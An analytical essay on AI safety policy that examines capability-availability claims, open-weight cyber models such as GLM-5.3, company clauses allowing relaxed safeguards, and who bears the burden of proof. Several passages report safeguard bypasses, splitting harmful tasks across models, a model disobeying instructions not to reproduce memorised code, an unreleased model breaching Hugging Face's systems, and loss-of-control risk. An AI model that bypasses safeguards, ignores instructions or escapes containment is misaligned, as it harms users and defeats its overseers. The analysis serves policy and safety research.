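The trial version of OpenAI's safety framework tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act on their own. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Under the new rules, the company prioritizes a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not say in the announcement which of these criteria persuasion fails.

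The severity and "net new" criteria are two obvious candidates. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Harm on that scale would be hard to trace to a chatbot's arguments. The "net new" criterion is an availability test because it excludes harms that people could already cause without advanced AI, using tools such as those of 2021. Propagandists could hire persuaders in 2021, but they could not have bought a million conversations for a few cents each, and the criterion also takes scale and cost into account.

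OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that this included monitoring how people used the models after release. These measures suit a closed model, but they cannot stop someone who privately runs an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI released later that year. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company was downgrading or excluding key risks. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "harmful manipulation" among its four risk tiers, so the company has brought back at least part of the category.

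Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, leading to "additional expected harm at severe scale". (Winsome Marketing quotes the wording but wrongly attributes it to OpenAI.) Google DeepMind (2025) said it wanted to address risks in proportion to their severity and reserve its strictest rules for the most critical threats. In April 2026 it added another type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

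The word "additional" makes DeepMind's threshold a test of marginal risk, but the quoted definition does not specify a baseline. The models in the 2026 study would add about 13 points compared with no persuasion and less than 5 compared with elite debaters. To apply the threshold, DeepMind would have to choose a baseline and then estimate the harm a shift of that size would cause, which none of these experiments measured.

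## How quickly such claims go out of date

In 2025, researchers found that a chatbot persuaded people no better than campaign advertisements, but this no longer held in 2026 tests of newer models. How quickly a claim about a capability goes out of date depends largely on whether the claim is that nobody else has it or that everybody does.

### Two kinds of ageing

A developer's claim that nobody else has a capability becomes false when a rival acquires it. The developer may not notice, because a competitor or an intelligence service can have the capability without announcing it.

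A claim that anyone can use AI to do something dangerous usually stays true much longer if it is based on an open-weight model, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, launched in August 2026, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. A claim based on a closed model can stop being true in a day, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed.

Even a claim about an open-weight model can go out of date if defences improve. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 148 fixed 22 security flaws found with Claude Opus 4.6, and Firefox 150 fixed 271 found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Someone with a downloaded model that can exploit one of those flaws can now use that flaw only against people who haven't updated Firefox.

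Such repairs remove flaws one at a time, so an attacker can look for another. A defence against a whole class of attacks gives more protection. For example, Firefox runs the code that displays websites in a sandbox, a part of the program with few powers, so an attacker who takes over that part still has to break out of it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how AI models searched for ways out. The models could assume that they already controlled the sandboxed part, and could even rewrite its code. They found flaws this way, but the browser's layered defences stopped some of their attempts.

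In biology, the nearest equivalents are vaccines and controls on laboratory materials, which take far longer to introduce than a browser update.

### From one model to a free download

Mythos Preview's clearest lead in April 2026 was in building exploits without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. In July, the open-weight Kimi K3 still could not use any of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench to take full control.

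Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model to find flaws through practice in controlled environments. Z.ai warned that the model was so capable that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while testing and strengthening its safety controls. Selected security partners got access in the meantime.

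*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* compares the model's ExploitBench score, from Z.ai's own testing, with those of other models:

| Model | ExploitBench score | Open-weight? |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4 percent | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2 percent | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 percent | Yes, after the delay |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5 percent | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78.0 percent | No |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored well below the best closed models of August but close to the 57.2 percent that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Another company's closed model had already overtaken Mythos Preview.

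In Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the score for each flaw combines everything the model achieved over three rounds. A model that reaches some stage of an exploit 30 percent of the time has a 66 percent chance of reaching it at least once in three independent rounds. Combining rounds is reasonable for judging an attacker who can keep trying, but it is less informative about a single attempt. The score also includes partial credit, so it doesn't show how many flaws GLM-5.3 fully exploited.

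### What outside testers found

Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Their own assessment, which Anthropic published on 29 September, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong abilities to build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than six months earlier.

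Two further assessments appeared in October. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved from one compromised application to other machines and extracted the target data.

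Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models with safeguards, so its assessment supports its own business. It had also warned in April that these abilities would spread. Its admission that a freely available model had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview is more credible, because it makes Anthropic's own product look less exceptional. CAISI does not sell models, but it belongs to a government competing with China over AI.

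Anthropic's comparison of safeguards deserves more caution. In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But the result for Claude covers only these techniques, and Amazon's researchers had already found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June.

Weak safeguards matter most to people who don't know how to train a model to stop refusing, because they may give up if it keeps refusing. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the lax safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but noted that defenders could use the same abilities.

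### The gap between a fix and an update

A two-week delay gives defenders little time. Even if one of Z.ai's partners had found a serious flaw on the first day, its users might not have received the fix before the weights came out.

Anthropic measured how long users waited for fixes to 18 flaws in the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read a fix as soon as its developers add it to the public code. Users could install the fix a median of 19 days later. During this period, called the patch gap, an attacker can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw and attack people still running the old version. Anthropic considered 19 days fast by industry standards and concluded that most other software was more exposed.

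Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap in Firefox. The researchers used the model to build a website that could steal files from the computer of a Firefox user who merely visited it, according to a result quoted in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, points out that a real attacker would also have to get people to visit the site, so the exploit is only one step of an attack.

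Each exploit of this kind stops working once users install the update. The method of building exploits from published fixes lasts longer, because Firefox's developers keep publishing new ones. A claim that anyone can exploit a particular Firefox flaw might therefore be out of date within a month, while the broader claim that anyone can turn newly published fixes into exploits could stay true for years.

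Mozilla is trying to make the second statement out of date too. It now releases small updates roughly weekly instead of roughly monthly. If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day and goes out with the next update, this cuts the average wait from about 15 days to between three and four days. But that is still enough time for an attacker whose model can build an exploit overnight.

### Judging a release by what has happened since

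In his essay, Lambert also reconsidered his view of how much harm open-weight models would do. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos Preview, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that there was little sign of serious damage. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He thought security incidents would have increased, but that this would have looked more like an acceleration than a sudden jump in risk.

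What people called "Black October" followed, with a wave of critical flaws in widely used software and reports of more hacks. On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for the expensive and difficult changes software companies would have to make. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not disaster.

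His first argument had two weaknesses. A month is a short time to look for harm, because criminals have to learn to use a new model, choose targets and carry out attacks that victims may not discover until much later. In June, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*) that much of the AI-made attack code researchers had seen in use was not very good, and that attackers' skills had not caught up with their ambitions. This was useful evidence about attackers at the time, but it gave little assurance about what they could do by October.

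The other weakness is that limited damage in September is weak evidence of what would have happened in April. By the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, defenders had been working with Mythos Preview for more than four months. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's partners used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If attackers had got the same model in April, they could have used it before defenders had fixed any of those flaws. The limited damage after GLM-5.3's release may therefore be evidence that the head start worked, rather than that it was unnecessary.

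Black October is weak evidence in the other direction. Reported flaws may have risen because defenders were searching more, and the rise doesn't show which models, if any, the attackers used. To link the increase in hacks to an open-weight model, investigators would need evidence from the attacks themselves.

### How falling prices make a capability more widely available

A capability can also spread without any model becoming more capable, because some people who could not afford it last year can afford it now. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate,

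cost after t years = starting cost ÷ 13^t

Anthropic's search for the OpenBSD flaw cost just under $20,000 in the spring of 2026. If the cost of such a search fell at the same rate, many more people could afford one within two years.

| Time since the original search | Cost of the same search |
|---|---|
| 0 months | $20,000 |
| 6 months | $5,500 |
| 12 months | $1,500 |
| 18 months | $430 |
| 24 months | $120 |

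The estimate is for benchmarks, and the cost of a long attack may not fall as fast. The table also leaves out the cost of people's time. If the search also requires $2,000 of work by an expert, the total falls from $22,000 to $3,500 in the first year, about sixfold instead of 13-fold. After two years, the expert's work makes up almost all of the cost, so cheaper models barely lower the total unless they also replace some of that work.

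Open-weight models have contributed to the fall in cost. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes them as much cheaper to run than the closed models they match. On a general index of economically useful tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 60 points at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. But costs do not fall with every release. The earlier GLM-5.2 cost $0.44 per task, although it scored seven points lower than GLM-5.3.

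Running a model in private is still expensive, but governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desktop computer, according to an essay on Lawfare, a national security website. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so even at half a byte each, its weights take up about 377 gigabytes and require three of the H200 chips mentioned earlier. That is far fewer than the ten or so that Kimi K3 needs, but still more than a home computer has. Someone who claims that criminals cannot afford to run such a model should therefore give the current cost and check it again later.

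### Putting a date on the claim

An availability claim should state which models the evaluator tested, under what conditions and when, and the date after which nobody should rely on it without a new test. For a claim that open-weight models cannot do something, the expiry date can be calculated from the lag:

expiry date = release date of the closed model + shortest plausible lag

AISI measured its lag of four to seven months from the release of the closed model, so this example starts there too. Suppose a company releases a closed model on 1 January. Researchers immediately compare it with the best open-weight models, find that only the closed model can complete a certain attack, and take six months to publish.

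| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The closed model comes out and the tests take place |
| 1 May | Earliest date on which an open-weight model is likely to match it |
| 1 July | The study appears |
| 1 August | Latest date on which an open-weight model is likely to match it |

The claim expires on 1 May, two months before it is published on 1 July. It may still be true in July, but if every lag between four and seven months is equally likely, there is a two in three chance that it is already false. A researcher who counted the four months from publication would set the expiry date at 1 November, six months too late.

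The problem is fairly new. With the six-to-ten-month lag that AISI measured for most of 2025, the same study would have appeared on the first day the claim was likely to be out of date. The range for the lag therefore needs updating too.

Faster publication helps. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model came out. Academic studies usually take longer, especially if they recruit hundreds of people, but the researchers can repeat a small part of the experiment with the newest open-weight model just before they publish. They could then write something like this:

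*On 20 June, none of the five open-weight models listed completed the attack in 20 attempts each, on a budget of $100 per attempt and with refusals trained out. Do not rely on this after 20 July.*

The expiry date in this example is a judgement, because the date given by the lag formula has already passed. By late June, an open-weight model that can do the task might appear in any month, so a result can't safely be used for long.

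An evaluator who claims that anyone can use a model to carry out a cyberattack should name the version of the software that the model attacked and the defences in place. The claim will remain true of that version, and readers can see whether it still applies to the software people use now.

### When to test again early

Some events should prompt a new test before the expiry date:

- A leading developer launches an open-weight model or announces one.
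- Someone publishes a version without refusals, an easy way round the safeguards, or better software for running the model.
- The cost of the task falls to, say, a quarter of what it was.
- The target's developers make a major repair or change how quickly they send out updates.
- Investigators find that attackers have used the capability.

Developers sometimes give advance notice of new models. In June, Z.ai's founder said publicly that the company would probably have an open-source model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year. Evaluators can also start testing a model before its weights are public, as CAISI and AISI did with Kimi K3. Results at that stage are especially useful because the developer can still reconsider releasing the weights.

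Even a small change in a model's version number is a good reason to repeat the test. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 solely by training GLM-5.2 further. The company wanted the model to be better at finding flaws, but its score at exploiting them more than doubled, which was not the goal. An evaluator who relied on the GLM-5.2 result would have missed the increase.

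The new test should also include new tasks. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws deliberately added to open-source programs. In about 80 percent of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory helped it succeed. A model that has memorised the original program can look for what has changed instead of working out what is dangerous. Pogorelec notes that cutting off its internet access doesn't prevent this. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when explicitly told not to.

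An evaluator who reuses the same public programs may therefore conclude that an open-weight model has caught up with the older closed model when it has only seen the code before. To check, the evaluator can write new programs, keep them private, and test both models on them.

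## Whether a capable rival makes another release harmless

If a developer has good, recent evidence that a rival's model can write working exploits and that the rival does little to prevent misuse, the developer may conclude that it could relax its own safeguards without adding much risk. The safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate work, and anyone they stop can use the rival's model instead.

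This conclusion needs more than a proven availability claim. Spelled out, the argument has seven premises:

1. The rival's model is at least as good at the dangerous task.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker.
3. People whom the developer's safeguards stop know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it.
4. Having both models is no more useful to them than having the rival's alone.
5. The harm does not grow with the number of people or systems using such models.
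6. Other developers will not relax their own safeguards in response.
7. A developer may do something dangerous if it adds little to the total risk.

The last premise is a moral claim, and the other six are factual. A developer that is 90 percent sure of each factual premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 53 percent sure that all six are true.

Most of the evidence behind availability claims concerns the rival's capability and safeguards, and even these are hard to judge from outside. Williams and colleagues note that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the danger threshold. A company knows far less about a competitor's model, and the competitor may exaggerate what the model can do or keep some of its safeguards secret. If the company overrates the model's capability or underrates its safeguards, relaxing its own safeguards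 will seem safer than it is. This is less of a problem when the rival's model is open-weight, because anyone can test it.

### What company policies allowed in 2025

Williams and colleagues examined the policies of six companies. Some of the companies considered competitors when choosing safeguards, and the others did so when deciding whether a model was dangerous.

| Company | What its 2025 policy provided | Where competitors mattered |
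|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Choosing safeguards |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer's highly capable model lacked comparable ones | Choosing safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | It might lower the security around a model if public models with weaker security had similar capabilities | Choosing safeguards |
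| Meta | A model was "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model" | Rating the danger |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models | Rating the danger |
| Amazon | It looked for material uplift over public research or existing tools, which might include other models | Rating the danger |

OpenAI's policy set its biological threshold relative to the tools of 2021, so a rival's release could not lower a model's danger rating. According to METR, Google DeepMind's biological threshold used a baseline without generative AI. Both companies would therefore have had to admit that a model was dangerous before citing a competitor to justify weaker safeguards. A company that takes competitors into account when rating danger may never have to give that justification.

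Suppose two companies each release a model that would let a small group carry out the same catastrophic attack. Read literally, Meta's wording would make neither model "critical", because the group could use the other one instead, even though the attack requires at least one of them. Meta's policy referred to models that "uniquely enable" such a scenario, but Williams and colleagues found it unclear how the company applied the test.

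Anthropic's exception had grown over time. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would have acted only in consultation with government authorities. From October 2024 it covered any developer that had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk itself. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind removed its February statement that its adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

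### What changed in 2026

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

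Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons regardless of what its competitors do, even if a rival's protections are weaker.

For the most advanced models, Anthropic's policy now works almost in reverse. Instead of an exception for when competitors are careless, it has commitments that apply when competitors are careful or far behind:

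- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, again delaying if necessary.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay.

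A single careless competitor with a highly capable model is therefore enough to stop either of the first two commitments from applying. They may also not apply if Anthropic lacks evidence about its competitors, which it expects in many cases. OpenAI's clause treats uncertainty the opposite way, because the company must confirm "rigorously" that a rival is dangerous before it can relax anything. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the commitments do not cover. The blogger thezvi nevertheless calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

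It is unclear whether the commitments about highly capable models apply yet. A model is highly capable if it meets Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Anthropic did not specify in the 10 November statement which future models it meant or when it expected them.

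OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025, and Fortune reported criticism of it at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework containing the clause as the foundation of its approach. In August the company was rewriting that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was doing so because one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

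Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced that it relaxed safeguards under such a clause. Anthropic rated every catastrophic risk it assessed as low or very low in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), so it did not need to argue that other developers were just as dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company loosened biology safeguards on one public model this year, but does not connect the change with a competitor.

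Both companies have also recently become more cautious about their strongest models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run of that kind. OpenAI released Astra in September with stronger safeguards. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These decisions show that competition does not always weaken safeguards. But both companies were worried about their own models, so the decisions are weak evidence of what either would do if a rival took its customers.

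The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro may be the best reason yet to use such a clause. It matched Claude Mythos 5 in the UK institute's simulated network attacks and refused nothing. This supports the argument for relaxing safeguards against such attacks in models no stronger than Mythos 5. The argument is much weaker for exploit writing, which Moonshot says it deliberately reduced in Kimi, and it does not apply to stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra.

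### Whether attackers would switch

Williams and colleagues doubt that every attacker stopped by one model would immediately switch to an equally useful one. If they all did, the first developer's safeguards would prevent very little misuse. Some attackers may not know that a more dangerous model exists, especially if its developer has not published what it can do. They may use a famous chatbot instead of a more capable model they have never heard of. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can require hardware and technical skill.

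Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 would-be attackers a year first try a well-known model. Its safeguards stop 95 of them, of whom 60 switch to a rival's unprotected model and 35 give up. So 65 get help, five from the first model and 60 from the rival's. If the first developer removes its safeguards, all 100 get help, an increase of 54 percent, even if the two models are equally capable.

The share who give up probably depends on who the attackers are. A state's hacking unit will compare several models and choose the best, while a teenager who wants to break into a school's network may stop after a few refusals. Removing safeguards can therefore increase misuse even if they do little against experts. Williams and colleagues rely on reasoning rather than data about how often people switch models, but developers could collect such data, for example by studying the criminal forums where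 people discuss which models to use.

OpenAI's clause requires the company to publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its safeguards and to share information supporting its claim about the rival. This makes the decision easier to challenge, but it could also tell attackers which model to use. The assumption that attackers know about the rival's model would then be true partly because of the disclosure.

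### Using two models together

An attacker can use more than one model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested what an attacker could do by splitting a harmful task between a strong model that refused harmful requests and a weaker model that was more likely to comply. The strong model did the parts that were difficult but looked innocent, and the weaker model did the parts that were easy but openly malicious.

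In some experiments, a person divided the task between the models. In others, the weak model wrote harmless problems related to the task, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. The tasks included writing insecure code, hacking scripts and manipulative social media posts. Using both models together succeeded much more often than using either alone.

The experiment is good evidence that a second model can help someone who already has the first. It is weaker evidence about relaxing safeguards, because the strong model helped while its safeguards were still working. Each request looked harmless, so there was nothing obvious to refuse. An unprotected rival can therefore make a well-protected model more useful to attackers, which is a reason to watch for suspicious patterns across many requests. The experiment does not show how much more an attacker would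 gain if the strong model stopped refusing altogether.

The gain could be large if the models have different strengths. Suppose an attack has two stages, and the chances of success with each model are as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Finding a way in | Taking control | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's model | 90 percent | 20 percent | 18 percent |
| Developer's model | 30 percent | 80 percent | 24 percent |
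| The better model at each stage | 90 percent | 80 percent | 72 percent |

If the developer removed its safeguards, an attacker who already had the rival's model could raise his chance of success from 18 to 72 percent by using both. Comparing the models only on whole attacks would miss this, because their separate success rates are similar and fairly low. A developer that wants to cite a rival's model as evidence that its own release is harmless should therefore test the two together as well as separately.

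### Accidents and loss of control

All of this concerns misuse, in which somebody looks for a model to do harm with. The argument from availability mostly fails for accidents, because the victim was not looking for a dangerous model. If a chatbot gives a sick person bad advice, it doesn't help him that another company's chatbot would have given the same advice.

The harm then depends on how many people use the unsafe model. Suppose one user in a million comes to serious harm each year without safeguards, and that safeguards prevent nine in ten of these cases. A company without safeguards and with 10 million users would cause 10 cases a year, as would a company with safeguards and 100 million users. If the larger company dropped its safeguards to match its rival, its own cases would rise to 100 and the total from 20 to 110. The increase of 90 would be the same if the rival had safeguards.

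Loss of control is similar, because each system that could escape human direction is another chance for something to go wrong. If one model has a 1 percent chance of causing such an event and a second has an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one event is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent

The second model adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as it would on its own. Ten such models would bring the total to 9.6 percent. But with misuse, a second identical model adds nothing if all attackers already use the first.

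The risks may not be independent, though. Developers build their models with similar methods, so one hidden flaw could affect them all. If two models would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the second adds nothing to the chance that at least one fails. But it might make the consequences of a failure worse. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped systems could amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. That is speculative, but it is another reason not to assume a second dangerous system is harmless.

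Companies therefore need to say which kind of harm they mean when they cite a competitor. OpenAI's clause lets it adjust safeguards only in the capability area where the rival is dangerous. This helps, but a single area can include both kinds of harm. A model that is very good at hacking can help a criminal or break out of a test environment by itself. A rival's model may give a company reason to relax its filter on users' requests, but not to stop monitoring what its own model does.

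### Whether others' carelessness is an excuse

Some people think that relaxing the safeguards would be wrong even if it added very little risk. The AI researcher David Krueger asks us to imagine a laboratory so careless that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. If its staff learn that another laboratory is equally careless, they have no better excuse than before. Krueger agrees that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair defence, but doubts that most people would accept it from someone risking everyone's lives.

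The example is persuasive, but it doesn't quite test the moral premise. Two careless laboratories are roughly twice as likely to start a pandemic as one, so each would be wrong even if judged only by the risk it adds. A better test would be a case in which each contribution makes no difference by itself.

Williams and colleagues give an example about asbestos. A worker is employed at five mines, each run by a different company, and none of the companies protects him from the dust. Exposure at any two mines is enough to cause a fatal cancer. If one company had protected him, he would still have died from his exposure at the other four, so each company can truthfully say that its carelessness made no difference. Yet together the five companies killed him, and at least four of them would have had to protect him to save his life.

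Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" what the defendant did, and by that test none of the five companies would be liable. Some legal systems set the test aside when several parties contribute to a harm, and would hold each company liable. Williams and colleagues think that AI developers could face similar claims. A developer that had recognised a danger, introduced safeguards and then weakened them because of a competitor would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

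One reply is that a release also does good. The mines could have protected their workers and still produced asbestos, whereas a developer that holds back a model deprives its users of something valuable. Anthropic makes a stronger version of this argument in its policy, saying that if a careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. This is a reasonable argument for continuing to build models, provided the developer is more careful than those who would replace it. It is a weaker argument for relaxing safeguards, since a company can usually keep developing models with its safeguards in place.

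Another reply is that Krueger has misunderstood the developers, who believe that their participation makes a good outcome more likely and do not excuse their work by saying that it adds little risk. Krueger answers that he is criticising the use of marginal risk as an accepted standard, whatever individual developers believe. He also objects that this standard ignores the possibility of an agreement to stop.

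Biological research offers a more favourable precedent. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more fairly low. But regulators oversee biological laboratories strictly and can refuse permission to the next one or impose new rules on all of them, so no laboratory has to decide for itself how much total risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's February report includes a useful check for companies without such a regulator. For each danger, it assesses both the risk that Anthropic's models add to those of other developers and the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the asbestos case, any one company would report no added risk on the first assessment but a worker's death on the second. A developer that reported both could not use its competitors to excuse its own conduct, although it would still be judging that conduct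 itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long and often critical review of the August edition, thezvi welcomes the inclusion of both assessments.

### How the least careful developer can set the standard

If each developer may weaken its safeguards when a rival's are weaker, one careless company can start a chain of reductions. This could happen quickly, because safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new internal monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. A company that spends this much while its competitors do not is at a disadvantage, and this permission gives it a respectable reason to stop. Safeguards can also weaken gradually, through the same risk creep that occurs when developers compare each new model with the last.

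Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed 12 companies' policies and warned that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards. They found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. This makes the problem worse, because a company without its own limit has little but its competitors' behaviour to measure itself against.

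OpenAI's clause is meant to prevent a race by requiring the company to keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. Such a rule stops careful companies from weakening their safeguards in response to each other, but a single careless company could still give them grounds to drop almost to its level. Suppose two careful companies have safeguards that stop 95 percent of harmful requests, and a third company's stop 20 percent. If both careful companies have this rule, neither can use the other as an excuse, because neither has weaker safeguards. But either could cite the third company and lower its own figure to 21 percent.

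OpenAI's other condition is stricter, requiring that the change not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In this example, a fall from 95 to 21 percent would meet that condition only if nearly everyone the safeguards no longer stopped would have used the third company's model anyway. But the clause does not define a "meaningful" increase, and OpenAI decides whether one has occurred.

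Anthropic's 2025 clause had no such minimum. The company would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate it. Its 2026 policy sets more conditions, which apply if the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on the argument that its models add relatively little. It must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

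These conditions make it harder for Anthropic to lower its standards quietly, but they do not set a minimum. They also don't cover what happens if the competitor improves. A closed rival may fix its safeguards within a week, which would remove Anthropic's reason for relaxing its own. A clause could make every reduction temporary and require the company to retest the rival before renewing it. A reduction based on an open-weight rival could last longer, because the rival's developer cannot withdraw the weights.

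Companies can also compare themselves with the most careful developer instead of the least careful. The policies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored between 8 and 34 percent, with a median of 18. A company that adopted the best practices found anywhere among them would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. These scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Anthropic partly does this by committing to try to match a competitor's better safeguards, though it can still release its models in the meantime.

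## Who should have to prove it, and how strongly

When a developer weakens its safeguards because a rival's are weak, the developer is usually the one who judges the evidence about the rival. A government that wants to restrict the developer's model may judge the same evidence differently, and then it matters who has to prove what.

The burden of proof determines who loses when there is too little evidence, and the standard of proof determines how much is enough. A criminal prosecutor has the burden and must meet a high standard, so a defendant who offers no evidence can still go free. Someone who sues a neighbour over a broken fence also has the burden, but in an English or American court they only have to show that their account is more likely true than not.

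Suppose a government has restricted a model, and the developer claims that rival models can already do the same dangerous task. The result depends on both the burden and the standard:

| Rule | Nobody has any evidence | Tests make the claim 80 percent likely |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must show that the claim is probably true | Restriction stays | Restriction ends |
| The developer must show that the claim is at least 95 percent likely | Restriction stays | Restriction stays |
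| The government must show that the claim is probably false | Restriction ends | Restriction ends |
| The government must show more than a 5 percent chance that the claim is false | Restriction ends | Restriction stays |

The developer could be required to show with 95 percent certainty that the capability is already widely available, or the government could be required to show more than 5 percent doubt. These two requirements lead to different results only when there is no good evidence.

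### Who should produce the evidence

The usual argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it chose to create the risk and profits from it. The developer also has the model, the staff and the test results. And availability is easier to prove than to disprove, because a government would have to test every serious rival to disprove it. OpenAI accepts this burden in its policy, which requires it to rigorously confirm a rival's capability before relaxing any safeguards.

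The argument is even stronger when a developer has advertised its model as uniquely dangerous, as Anthropic had with Mythos, the model underlying Fable 5. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

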